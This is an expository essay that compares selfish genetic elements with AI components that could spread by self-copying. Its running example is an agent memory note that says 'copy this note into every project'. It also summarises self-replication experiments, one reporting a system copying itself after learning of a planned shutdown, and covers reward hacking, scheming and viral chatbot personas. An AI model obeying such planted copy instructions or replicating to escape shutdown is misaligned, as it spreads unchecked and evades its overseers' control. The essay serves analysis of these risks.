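# Could selfish replicating components arise inside AI training and agent systems?

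## Replicators, and the parts of an AI system that get copied

Genomes contain stretches of DNA that have spread because they promote their own copying, and some of them harm the organism that carries them. AI systems also have parts that people and programs copy, such as files of trained numbers, written instructions and stored notes. Could some of those parts spread in the same way, without benefiting the system around them and without anyone having designed them to? In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current trends may soon lead to AI whose components undergo Darwinian evolution, and that debates on AI safety have underrated this possibility.

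Suppose a company uses a programming agent, an AI program that works through a task by itself and keeps a file of notes for later tasks. One note in the file reads "copy this note into every project", and it contains no facts about the code and no advice. The agent reads its notes at the start of a job, follows this one, and writes the line into the notes of the new project, where another agent reads it. In a few weeks the line could be in forty projects, while a useful note on how to run the tests is still only in the project it was written for. The example is crude, since a capable agent might well ignore such a line and a programmer who saw it would delete it. But it illustrates how a note could spread without being useful, even though usefulness and being copied usually go together in software.

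### Replicators and hosts

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word *replicator* in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because "gene" was too narrow for a general account of evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his later definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A slightly narrower sense works better for AI, in which a replicator is anything whose structure some process copies and whose differences carry over into the copies. A photocopied page qualifies, because a smudge on it appears on the photocopy and on any photocopy of that photocopy. Bolts stamped out by a press are not replicators, because a scratch on one bolt never appears on the next.

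A replicator can depend entirely on outside machinery to copy it. DNA needs the machinery of a cell, much as the page needs the photocopier, though some of Dawkins's critics misread him as claiming that DNA could multiply on its own. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that living things in general also depend on outside help to reproduce. Viruses use their host's machinery, and humans need a mate and certain amino acids from their food. So the note in the example is a replicator even though the agent does all the copying.

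A *host* is the larger whole that carries a replicator. An organism is the host of a gene, and a model or agent system is the host of a *component*, which is any part of an AI system that can persist or be copied. Dawkins called the host a "vehicle". The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", meaning anything that interacts with its environment as a unit and so changes which replicators increase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* gives an individual deer as an example of an interactor. A deer that outruns a wolf leaves more copies of its genes, including genes that had nothing to do with running.

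Dawkins gave replicators three properties: longevity, fecundity (how many copies arise) and copy-fidelity. Whether fidelity is high enough depends on the strength of selection. The biologist George Williams, on whose work Dawkins built, counted something as a gene in the evolutionary sense only if selection for or against it was several times stronger than its rate of change. Suppose a note's wording leads agents to make 5% more copies of it per round than of other notes, but they garble 20% of those copies. Relative to a rival that agents copy faithfully, the number of intact copies changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 each round, so the original wording becomes relatively rarer despite being copied more often.

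### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection. A population evolves this way when its members vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in that respect. Notes in a project file can meet all three conditions. Their wordings differ, agents copy some wordings more often than others, and a copied note keeps the wording that led to its copying.

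Selection does not require DNA or any other particular mechanism of inheritance, and it does not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin's simplest example is a test tube that holds RNA, its building blocks, and an enzyme that does all the copying. Copying errors produce mutants, and some mutants are copied faster. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes.

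Selection works across a wide range of copying accuracy between garbled and perfect, so copies can be less exact than Dawkins supposed. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the exact replicator as a special case of Lewontin's conditions, which need only a positive resemblance between parent and offspring. Hintze observes that a language model that reproduces by copying its own file does not evolve, because every copy is identical and there are no differences for selection to act on.

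A component can also become common without selection. If a model that rewords prompts always makes them politer, polite prompts will take over whether or not they are copied more often. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a study in which agents inherit their standing instructions, therefore includes a neutral condition, where instructions are still reworded but success doesn't affect which agents reproduce. Only the difference between this condition and the one where success does affect reproduction can be attributed to selection.

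Selection can act on a replicator and its host at the same time, because Lewontin's conditions can hold for both. The mould *Aspergillus* has a mutant particle, carried outside the cell nucleus, that displaces the normal version within mixed moulds. A mould with only the mutant dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant, selection among whole moulds favours the normal type, and the mixture persists. Selection also acts at two levels in the agent example. The company keeps the agents that finish their work, and agents copy the notes that lead to copying. A note on running the tests may benefit from both kinds of selection. The note that contains only a request to be copied spreads within the files and takes up a little of its host's reading time. It is a selfish component in the rough sense that it spreads through its effect on its own copying and does not serve the host's objective.

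Most evolutionary arguments about AI concern hosts, meaning whole AI systems. The textbook section *Evolutionary Pressures* applies Lewontin's conditions to them: systems differ, later generations keep some of their traits, and developers make more copies of the systems that seem more useful. All three conditions can hold even if no part inside any system spreads on its own account.

### How training changes a model

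A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit of a neural network affects others.

Developers set the weights by *gradient descent*. The model starts with random weights and predicts tokens in existing text. A formula, the *loss*, measures how wrong the predictions were, and calculus gives a slope for each weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The *optimiser*, the program in charge of training, then moves every weight a small step downhill:

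new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.800, the slope is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.795. The optimiser repeatedly updates all the weights together this way, using fresh text each time.

*From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) reports that next-token prediction alone proved a poor way to get the answers people want. Developers therefore train the model further, which is called *fine-tuning*. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, and a person or a program scores the attempts. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A score often covers a whole attempt, so steps that contributed nothing to it can also become more likely. This can strengthen a habit of calling a certain tool at the start of every task, even if the call doesn't help.

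*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns only the behaviour that appears in those outputs and does not receive the teacher's weights. Hintze describes this kind of teaching as passing on part of what the parent knows, whereas copying a weight file passes on everything.

### What surrounds a model in an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions, returns the results to the model and lets it continue. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that must add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the change for review. The model's weights may stay fixed throughout the task. Much of what makes the agent reliable is outside the weights,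 in files and programs that people can change without training the model.

The *prompt* is the text the model receives, and the *system prompt* is the part of it that gives standing instructions for every task. The whole prompt has to fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. A *memory store* holds notes that outlast a session, and a retrieval program searches it and puts the entries that seem relevant into the prompt. *Tools* are programs the agent can call, such as a web search or a code runner. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for how agents find and use tools. A *skill* is a saved procedure, often a plain file of instructions, sometimes with code attached. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) follows skills through representation, acquisition, retrieval and selection,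 and evolution, and some of these software stages resemble biological processes.

Zhou and colleagues point out that memory entries and skills compete for room in the context window. This resembles the competition between versions of a gene for one place on a chromosome. Dawkins thought ideas in human culture lacked this kind of competition.

Agents also work in teams, where one agent hands out tasks and the others report back, or all of them read and write to a common store. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe how OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. Each shared finding travels along a *transmission channel*, which is any route by which a component gets from one place, agent or model generation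 to the next. Within hours, a team can do a great deal of *horizontal transmission*, which is copying between agents that are not parent and offspring.

### What does the copying

The components differ in what copies them and in the criteria the copier uses to select what to copy.

| Component | What does the copying | What the choice depends on | How exact the copy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight during training | Nothing; the optimiser changes it in place | Slope of the loss | No copy |
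| Subnetwork, a group of weights that does one job | An engineer, who copies the whole model | Performance of the whole model | Exact, but the rest comes too |
| Whole weight file | An engineer, or an agent with access to the file | Test results, cost, demand | Exact |
| Fine-tuned version of a model | An engineer copies the file, then the optimiser alters the copy | Performance on the new task | Exact at first, then altered |
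| Behaviour passed on by distillation | A training program that feeds a teacher's outputs to a student | Which outputs the engineer keeps | Partial |
| Prompt | An engineer, a human user, or an agent that starts another agent | Results, or a user's liking for it | Exact if pasted, loose if a model rewords it |
| Memory entry | A retrieval program, into the prompt; the agent, back into a store | Match with the current task; the agent's response to the text | Exact on retrieval, loose if the agent summarises |
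| Skill file | A user or agent that installs it | Its description and apparent usefulness | Exact until someone edits it |
| Tool-use habit | The optimiser strengthens it in place; records of past work carry it into a later model's training | Reward, and which records the engineer keeps | Partial |

Some of these copies are never copied again. When a retrieval program puts a memory entry into a prompt, that copy disappears at the end of the session unless the agent writes it down again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a requirement that a replicator's copies must themselves produce copies. By that standard, an entry that a program retrieves a thousand times has not reproduced if no agent ever rewrites it. Biologists draw a similar distinction between genes in eggs and sperm, which can be passed on indefinitely, and genes in the rest of the body, which die with it.

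Agents also edit what they copy. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this is Lamarckian inheritance: offspring receive what the parent learned. Improvements spread faster this way than under Darwinian inheritance, where inherited behaviour is fixed and only selection changes the population. Lewontin's conditions apply to both kinds because they don't specify where variation comes from.

Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A weight file on a company's servers is close to the breeder scenario. A note that agents pass among themselves is closer to the ecosystem scenario, because agents can copy it repeatedly without anyone looking at it.

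### Why weights are the hardest case

At each training step, the optimiser replaces a weight's value with a single new one, so there is no population of weights in which some leave more descendants than others. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls gradient descent within one training run "developmental optimisation", which likens it to the growth of an organism rather than the evolution of a species. On this account, whole trained models evolve as people copy, modify, distil or abandon them. Dalla Riva is cautious even about this, and finds the evolutionary assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations of models than for the commercial market.

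*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) leaves more room for selection inside a model. Training begins with many random weights, and gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error while others fade. But the paper acknowledges that this cycle does not repeat, because gradient descent has no built-in step that generates new variation on top of what survived. An amplified pattern of weights has also grown stronger without reproducing, as a muscle does with exercise. Dalla Riva's position therefore seems right for gradient descent taken by itself.

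Copying the finished model does not help a subnetwork much either. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher treated all the genetic material of an asexual organism as a single gene, since it is inherited as a block, and Dawkins agreed that without sex the whole genome can count as one replicator. A weight file is also copied as a block. Ten thousand copies of a model contain ten thousand copies of every subnetwork in it, so no subnetwork becomes more common relative to the others. For that to happen, a subnetwork would have to be copied into another model, or to another place in the same one, without the rest. Distillation might allow this, since it carries over some behaviours and drops others. Merging, in which engineers combine several models into one, might too. Nisioti and colleagues liken it to the crossing-over of chromosomes.

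## What makes a component selfish

A *selfish component* spreads because of its effect on its own copying, not because it serves its host's objective. One example is a note that contains only a request to copy it, which can spread without helping anyone. A typing error in a popular note can also spread without helping anyone, but it is not selfish because it does nothing to cause its own copying.

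The idea of a selfish component comes from genetics. In 1945 the botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote about B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that some plants carry and can live without. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, quote his conclusion that they "need only be useful to themselves." Ågren and Clark define selfish genetic elements as stretches of DNA that promote their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if they are useless or harmful to the organism. *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies* uses a narrower definition, counting DNA as selfish only if it has a transmission advantage and gives the organism no benefit. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* uses a similar standard.

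For an organism, a benefit is anything that leads to more surviving offspring. An AI system has no single equivalent, since its developers' intentions, its training score and its owner's reasons for keeping it can all differ. Here, the host's objective means the standard people or programs actually use to decide which systems to keep, copy or strengthen. This is the loss or reward for a model in training, and usually finished work, as measured by the company running it, for a working agent.

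### A counterfactual test

The word "because" makes the definition causal, so testing whether a component meets it requires an experiment. The experiment would vary the component's effect on its own copying while holding its contribution to the host's objective fixed, and measure whether its spread changes.

An experimenter could test whether the note that reads "copy this note into every project" spreads because of that request. They would write a second version of the same length that also contains no advice but leaves out the request, and put each version in five projects that are otherwise alike. If after a month the first version is in forty projects and the second is still in five, the request caused the spread.

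Holding the note's contribution fixed is hard because copying takes time and may slow the agent's real work. The experimenter could add an instruction to the control note for a useless task that takes as long as copying, then check that agents with either note finish the same amount of work.

Inside a model, the nearest equivalent is to remove a part and see what changes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which tendencies training favours, suggests measuring a computation's influence by setting some weights to zero and calculating how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. The essay offers this only as an illustration, since removing weights this way may not correspond to anything meaningful. The measured influence on behaviour can also grow without any copying.

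### Selection between systems and inside them

A component can gain ground inside its hosts while it holds those hosts back. The *Price equation*, named after the geneticist George Price, shows which effect is larger. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, gives its two-level form:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

- p is the component's frequency in one system, such as the share of a team's agents that have a certain note.
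- p̄ is the average of p over all systems, weighted by their size at the start.
- Δ means the change over one round, so Δp is the change inside one system and Δp̄ is the overall change.
- w is a system's relative growth: its growth factor divided by the average growth factor. The average of w is therefore 1.
- Cov(w, p) is the covariance of growth and frequency: the average of w × p, minus the average of w times the average of p. It is negative if systems with more of the component grow less.
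- E is the average over systems, with the same weights.

The first term is the change due to selection between systems. The second is the change inside them, with faster-growing systems counting for more.

Suppose a company runs two teams of 1,000 agents each, and every agent has its own file of notes. A self-promoting note is in 800 files in the first team and 200 in the second. The note slows the agents down, so the company shrinks the first team and expands the second. Meanwhile, agents in both teams copy the note to their neighbours.

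| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frequency of the note, p | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Growth, w | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Frequency after copying | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Change inside the team, Δp | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Agents at the end | 900 | 1,100 |
| Agents with the note at the end | 810 | 352 |

The two terms are:

Cov(w, p) = (0.9 × 0.8 + 1.1 × 0.2) / 2 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.03

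E(wΔp) = (0.9 × 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.12) / 2 = +0.111

They add up to +0.081, so the overall frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.581. Counting the agents gives the same result, since 1,162 of the 2,000 now have the note. The note has spread even though the company favoured the team with less of it. If copying had added only two percentage points in each team, the gain inside the teams would have been 0.02, and the overall frequency would have fallen to 0.49.

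The outcome also depends on how the component is distributed across groups. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) weights selection between groups by the share of all variation that lies between them. In this example the share is 36%, because both teams contain some agents with the note and some without it. Selection between teams would have to be about 1.8 times as strong, per unit of variation, as selection inside them to balance it. If every agent in one team had the note and no agent in the other did, all the variation would lie between teams, and copying inside them could not change anything. A subnetwork is close to this case, since each copy of a model's weight file either contains it or doesn't.

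The equation can't identify causes. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), which applies it to machine learning, describes its extension to many levels as true by definition. The first term would still be −0.03 if the company had shrunk the first team because of its old hardware. The second term would still be +0.111 if agents had copied the note for its good advice, or if a program that rewords notes kept turning other notes into this one. Only an experiment like the counterfactual test can distinguish between these explanations.

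### What is not a selfish component

A useful component also spreads, but it does so by serving the host's objective. For example, agents copy a note on how to run the tests because it helps them finish their work, and they would stop copying it if the advice became wrong.

A *hitchhiker* spreads only because it is attached to something useful. Hintze produced an example with small language models that reproduce by means of a text. The text is a program that trains a new model, and the new model writes the text out again with occasional errors. One version included about a thousand bytes of comments, which the program ignores. An error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 offspring of that mutant had the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. The altered word was copied because the code around it worked, not because it helped the text reproduce.

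A *local optimum* is a setting of the weights from which every small change makes the loss worse, although a better setting exists further away. Bad behaviour can persist there because gradient descent can't find a small step that reduces the loss. This doesn't mean that the behaviour spreads, though people disagree about whether local optima could contain subnetworks that protect themselves, called "demons".

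In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not want, for example by writing the expected test answers straight into its code. The optimiser strengthens this behaviour because it raises the score of the whole model. The fault is in the score, and no part of the model has gained at the expense of the whole, as measured by that score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that, in general, AIs will have computations whose effects on behaviour lead to their own selection. In reinforcement learning, such computations are selected for raising reward. A computation that gains influence this way is not selfish, because it serves the host's objective even if its effects are unwelcome.

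A *scheming* model behaves well in training because it has a long-term goal and expects deployment to help it reach that goal. Scheming is a property of a whole model, which must understand its situation and plan ahead. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, points out that a schemer can behave in training exactly like a model whose only goal is reward, or like one with a collection of habits that happen to score well. A self-copying note can spread without any such plan, even through agents that have no hidden goals.

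An attacker's worm is text or code that someone writes to spread from one agent to another. It is a selfish component by the counterfactual test, because it stops spreading without the part that causes its copying, but it differs in origin from one that arises by itself. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) treats computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, since they have an intelligent designer and often don't mutate. A successful worm is good evidence that a transmission channel can carry selfish components, but no evidence that one would arise there without a designer.

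Whole models can also copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 32 AI systems could set up a separate, running copy of themselves on another device. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that some models could also break into the machine that would hold the copy.

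These experiments matter for controlling AI, but they are about copying hosts. The researchers told the systems to replicate, although Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system did so without explicit instruction after it received information about a planned shutdown. In either case the whole weight file is copied together, so in the Price equation self-copying can raise w for the whole model but leaves Δp at zero for each part.

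### Hard cases

Some notes contain both good advice and a request to copy them. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need four versions of a note: one with both, one with only the advice, one with only the request, and one with neither. Suppose the number of copies grows each month by a factor of 1.32 with both, 1.2 with only the advice, and 1.1 with only the request, and does not grow with neither. The note then spreads partly because it is useful and partly because of the request, so its selfishness is better treated as a matter of degree. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a simulation in which random programs overwrite one another. The successful lineages could both solve problems and replicate, while programs that solved problems but could not replicate were overwritten by programs that could.

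Biologists have separated the two effects in a living animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a pair of neighbouring genes that make a toxin and its antidote. Sperm deliver the toxin to every embryo, and embryos that don't inherit the antidote gene die, so the pair spreads when carriers mate with non-carriers. Long, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host*, removed that advantage by studying worms that fertilise themselves, with no males present. They disabled the toxin gene in some of the worms. Those with the working gene still had a higher relative fitness, 1.06. Those without it had 6% fewer offspring and were 7% smaller three days after hatching. Repairing the gene removed the disadvantage.

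The strict definition would not count this pair as selfish because it benefits the worm, even though the toxin still kills embryos. A definition by degrees fits this case better, and how selfish a component is depends on its surroundings. In a mathematical model by Long and colleagues, with all worms mating and no loss of fitness for the host, the pair at its fastest spreads about as quickly as a gene that gives a 44% advantage. But wild *C. elegans* mate with others only about 1% of the time, so killing non-carriers does little to help the pair spread, and its usefulness to the worm may explain more of its success. Similarly, a request for copying in a note has no effect if the agent reading it can't write to other agents' files, but the same note could be strongly selfish in a system with a shared store.

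A component can also spread selfishly at first and later stop being selfish. *On causal roles and selected effects* attributes about half of the human genome to elements that spread, or once did, through selection within genomes. A few of them later took on a role in controlling other genes, a change that biologists call domestication. The paper argues against using this later role to explain their original spread. An experimenter can avoid that mistake by applying the counterfactual test to each period separately. Suppose a company finds the self-copying line in its project files, decides it is useful for marking which projects its agents have worked on, and has a program insert it everywhere. Deleting the request would no longer change the line's spread, so the line is no longer selfish, although selfishness still explains its original spread.

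A useful component can also become selfish, particularly if something makes spare copies of it that are free to change. *Recurrent evolution of selfishness from an essential tRNA synthetase in Caenorhabditis tropicalis* traces three selfish toxin genes in another roundworm to duplicates of a gene the worm can't live without.

The last difficult case is a component that a person plants and that then evolves. Having a designer doesn't disqualify a component, since geneticists study engineered selfish elements alongside natural ones. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026), for example, introduces a journal series on both. But the component's history should record which traits were designed and which evolved. Suppose a researcher plants a self-copying note, agents reword it as they pass it on, and after fifty rounds a shorter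 version has displaced the original. The researcher gave the note its ability to spread, while variation and selection produced the shorter wording, provided that it won because agents copied it more often and not merely because they tend to shorten everything. Boudry distinguishes domesticated animals from feral ones by who controls their reproduction. By that standard, the note became feral when agents, rather than the researcher, determined which versions multiplied.

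### Selfishness without intention

A component can be selfish without wanting anything. Dawkins, whom Ågren and Clark quote, was willing to ask what a selfish gene is "trying to do", as long as he could translate the question back into respectable terms. For a note, the translation is that wordings that lead to more copies become more common. The agent that makes the copies needn't intend this either, and may just be following what looks like an instruction.

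Boudry makes a similar point about deception in *What Does AI Want?*. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know it is deceiving anyone. Its genes can still have "interests" in a limited sense, because their effects determine how common they will be in later generations. Boudry argues that a language model's apparent deception is different once the model is in use, because the deception's success does not affect whether the model is copied. That is plausible for a single model with fixed weights, although customers' reactions can influence which models a company keeps. The argument does not apply to notes and prompts, because their future numbers depend directly on what agents do after reading them, which is the kind of feedback Boudry requires.

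This also affects what observers should look at when a chatbot takes on a *persona*, a character with its own name, manner and apparent wishes. Users have passed on texts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in models, people and the texts that pass between them, and that the persona is "more like a symptom". Douglas compares the pattern to a virus, which can't move or act by itself, and to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way.

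A persona's intentions can therefore differ from the effects of the pattern that produces it. A persona might sincerely want to live peacefully with humans while the pattern spreads aggressively and takes up more and more of its users' time. The persona's sincerity might even help the pattern spread. If users pass on a text because the persona seems distressed about being switched off, selection will favour texts that produce such personas, whether or not the distress is real. Douglas concludes that people can't judge how dangerous a pattern is from how nice its persona seems, or even from how nice the persona is.

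Some readers of the post doubted that anything was replicating. One objected that gradient descent, not natural selection, produces these entities. That is a good argument about weights, but Douglas's replicator is a pattern that also exists in text, where the wording can vary from copy to copy. Another reader offered the simpler explanation that training rewards vaguely spiritual talk that some users enjoy, so a model produces it afresh in each conversation and the texts that users exchange are incidental. The counterfactual test could in principle decide between these accounts. If users pass on texts that evoke equally appealing personas, but only some of the texts encourage further sharing, Douglas's account predicts that those texts will spread further. If the talk comes from training alone, the encouragement should have little effect on how far they spread.

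A third reader thought that a persona that knew it was part of a parasite would have the advantage, because it could plan how to spread and pretend to care. That may be true while nobody is checking for malicious intentions. But a reply under the post pointed out that if people learn to detect them, selection will still favour personas with benign intentions that happen to spread well.

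## How transposons and drive genes spread against the interest of their host

In April 1980 *Nature* published two papers arguing that much of the DNA in animals and plants may do nothing for the organism. The first, by W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, described cells as environments in which DNA replicates, mutates and evolves (White (2012), *Quote of the day*, reproduces the central passage). A mutation that helps a sequence persist inside cells can therefore spread without affecting the body, which they called "non-phenotypic selection". Biologists usually explained a stretch of DNA by what it did for the body, but they don't need to find a use for a sequence once they have shown that it persists this way.

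The second paper, Orgel and Crick's *Selfish DNA* (1980), defines selfish DNA in its purest form as DNA that spreads by making extra copies of itself within the genome and contributes nothing specific to the organism. Orgel and Crick wanted to explain why some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, since it seemed implausible that a salamander needed 20 times as many different genes. They compared the spread of selfish DNA to that of a fairly harmless parasite.

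Orgel and Crick also explained why natural selection does not quickly remove surplus DNA. A sequence of 1,000 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, makes up a millionth of a billion-base-pair genome. If it harms the organism in proportion to its size, selection needs several million generations to eliminate it. Larger amounts have visible effects. For example, herbaceous plants with more than 10 picograms of DNA per cell rarely have short generations. Orgel and Crick therefore expected a shifting balance, in which selfish DNA spreads within genomes and selection removes the organisms that carry too much of it. They admitted that the evidence suggested this but did not prove it.

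Their proposal was controversial, but biologists now know that *transposons*, stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves to new places in the genome, make up the largest single fraction of many genomes. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a January 2026 review, contrasts transposons with genes that spread by *meiotic drive*, in which a gene gets into more than the usual half of its carrier's eggs or sperm.

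### Genes that kill rival sperm and spores

Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs, sperm or spores with only one copy of each chromosome. An organism with two different versions of a gene normally passes each version to half of its offspring. A *driver* is a version that is passed to more than half of the offspring.

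The *wtf* genes of fission yeast are among the simplest known drivers. When fission yeast reproduces sexually, two cells fuse and then divide into four spores. Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017) worked out how one of these genes, *wtf4*, kills spores that don't inherit it, in *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*. The cell makes a poison from a shorter reading of the gene and an antidote from a longer one. The poison gets into all four spores, but the antidote is concentrated in the two that inherited *wtf4*, so the other two usually die. About 98% of the surviving spores have the gene.

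Very different proteins can act as meiotic drivers. In *Dramatically diverse Schizosaccharomyces pombe wtf meiotic drivers all display high gamete-killing efficiency*, Bravo Núñez, Sabbarini and colleagues (2020) tested 12 more genes that looked like drivers. Eight of them were drivers, and seven of those were passed to more than 90% of the surviving offspring, although some of the proteins shared as little as 30% of their sequence.

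The *t haplotype* of the house mouse is a large block of genes on chromosome 17. Males with one copy pass it to 90–100% of their offspring, while females with one copy pass it to about half. Its products disturb a protein that controls the sperm's tail, but sperm that carry the t haplotype make a version of that protein that partly restores their ability to swim. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant of the haplotype.

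*Segregation Distorter*, or SD, is a fruit fly chromosome with a shortened extra copy of a gene called *RanGAP*. The extra copy leads to the death of sperm that carry a rival chromosome with a target called *Responder*, a run of repeated DNA. Chromosomes with fewer than about 100 repeats are safe, which is how SD chromosomes survive without an antidote. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, found that without suppressors one SD chromosome went to all of a male carrier's offspring.

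Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, used gene editing to delete the extra *RanGAP* from the same chromosome, leaving the rest unchanged. Transmission fell to 54%, close to the fair rate of 50%, so the extra gene causes the chromosome's advantage.

### Drive into the egg

Female meiosis also produces four cells in many species, but only one leads to an egg. A chromosome can therefore gain by getting into that cell, without having to kill anything.

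In maize, an abnormal version of chromosome 10 called Ab10 does this with *knobs*, long blocks of repeated DNA. It also carries genes for motor proteins that pull the knobs quickly towards the ends of a dividing cell. The divisions that lead to an egg produce a row of four cells, and the egg comes from the lowest one. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* describes how paired chromosomes first exchange segments, so that each of two cells gets one strand with a knob and one without. When these cells divide, the knobbed strands reach the outer ends first and so end up in the top and bottom cells of the row. Plants with one copy of Ab10 pass it to about 70–83% of their offspring through the egg. Plants with two copies make fewer seeds and less viable pollen, and only about 6% of maize lines carry Ab10.

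### A model of drive

To calculate when a driver spreads, suppose that a large population mates at random and that p is the driver's frequency among all copies of the gene. Organisms with one copy of the driver have normal fitness and pass it to a share k of their offspring. Organisms with two copies have fitness 1 − s, so s = 1 means they leave no offspring.

Random mating gives a share p² of organisms with two copies and 2p(1 − p) with one. Average fitness is 1 − sp², and the driver's frequency in the next generation is:

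p′ = [p²(1 − s) + 2p(1 − p)k] / (1 − sp²)

Subtracting p gives the change in one generation:

Δp = p(1 − p)[(2k − 1) − sp] / (1 − sp²)

The sign of the term in square brackets determines whether the driver becomes more or less common. The term 2k − 1 is its gain within organisms that carry one copy, and sp is its loss through selection between organisms. These correspond to the two terms of the Price equation.

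When the driver is rare, sp is close to zero, and the driver spreads if k is greater than one half. This holds even if two copies are lethal, because almost every copy of a rare driver is in an organism that has only one. As it becomes common, more organisms have two copies and the loss grows. The driver stops spreading when the loss equals the gain, at the frequency:

p = (2k − 1) / s

If this is 1 or more, the driver takes over entirely.

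With k = 0.9 and s = 1, a driver that starts at 1% reaches about 66% in ten generations and settles at 80%. Average fitness is then 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so 64% of the offspring die or are sterile. A less harmful driver, with s = 0.8, takes over completely and lowers average fitness further, to 0.2.

The same reasoning applies when a gene drives in only one sex, but the numbers differ. For a driver like the lethal forms of the t haplotype, which drives only in males, the share of adults that carry it settles at 1 − √(1/k − 1). With k = 0.9, two thirds of adults are carriers and 20% of offspring die, compared with 64% when the gene drives in both sexes. If k = 1, every living adult is a carrier. *High frequency of a lethal gene te in a laboratory stock* attributes this limiting case to a 1957 paper by Bruck.

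The model also assumes that one copy of the driver does not reduce its carrier's fitness. *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* relaxes this assumption by letting the poison harm these carriers too, depending on how diluted it is. In general, if organisms with one copy have fitness 1 − c, a rare driver's frequency is multiplied by about 2k(1 − c) each generation. The driver spreads readily only if this factor exceeds 1.

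The yeast driver *wtf4* is almost exactly at the threshold for spreading when rare. Killing rival spores destroys nearly half of the carrier's spores, which leaves it with a fitness of about 0.51, and 2 × 0.98 × 0.51 is 1.00. The killing reduces the number of spores without *wtf4* but doesn't increase the number with it, so it hardly helps the gene while it is so rare that most of its competitors come from other parents. In one generation of random mating, *wtf4* would rise from 5% to only about 5.2%. If the killing did not reduce its carrier's fitness, it would rise to about 9.6%.

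Population size affects whether a new driver survives. López Hernández, Helston and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers*, simulated populations of 10 to 100,000 organisms, starting each population with one copy of a driver. The driver survived most often in the small populations, where one copy is a larger share of the total. In large populations, it often disappeared by chance before it became common enough to spread quickly.

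### Why drivers are often rare

*Mendel's First Law* lists SD, the t haplotype and Ab10 among the drivers that don't spread to the whole population because carrying two copies harms the organism. Hall and Dawe (2017), in *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize*, reach the same general conclusion from a more detailed model, which includes separate harms to seeds, pollen and seedling survival.

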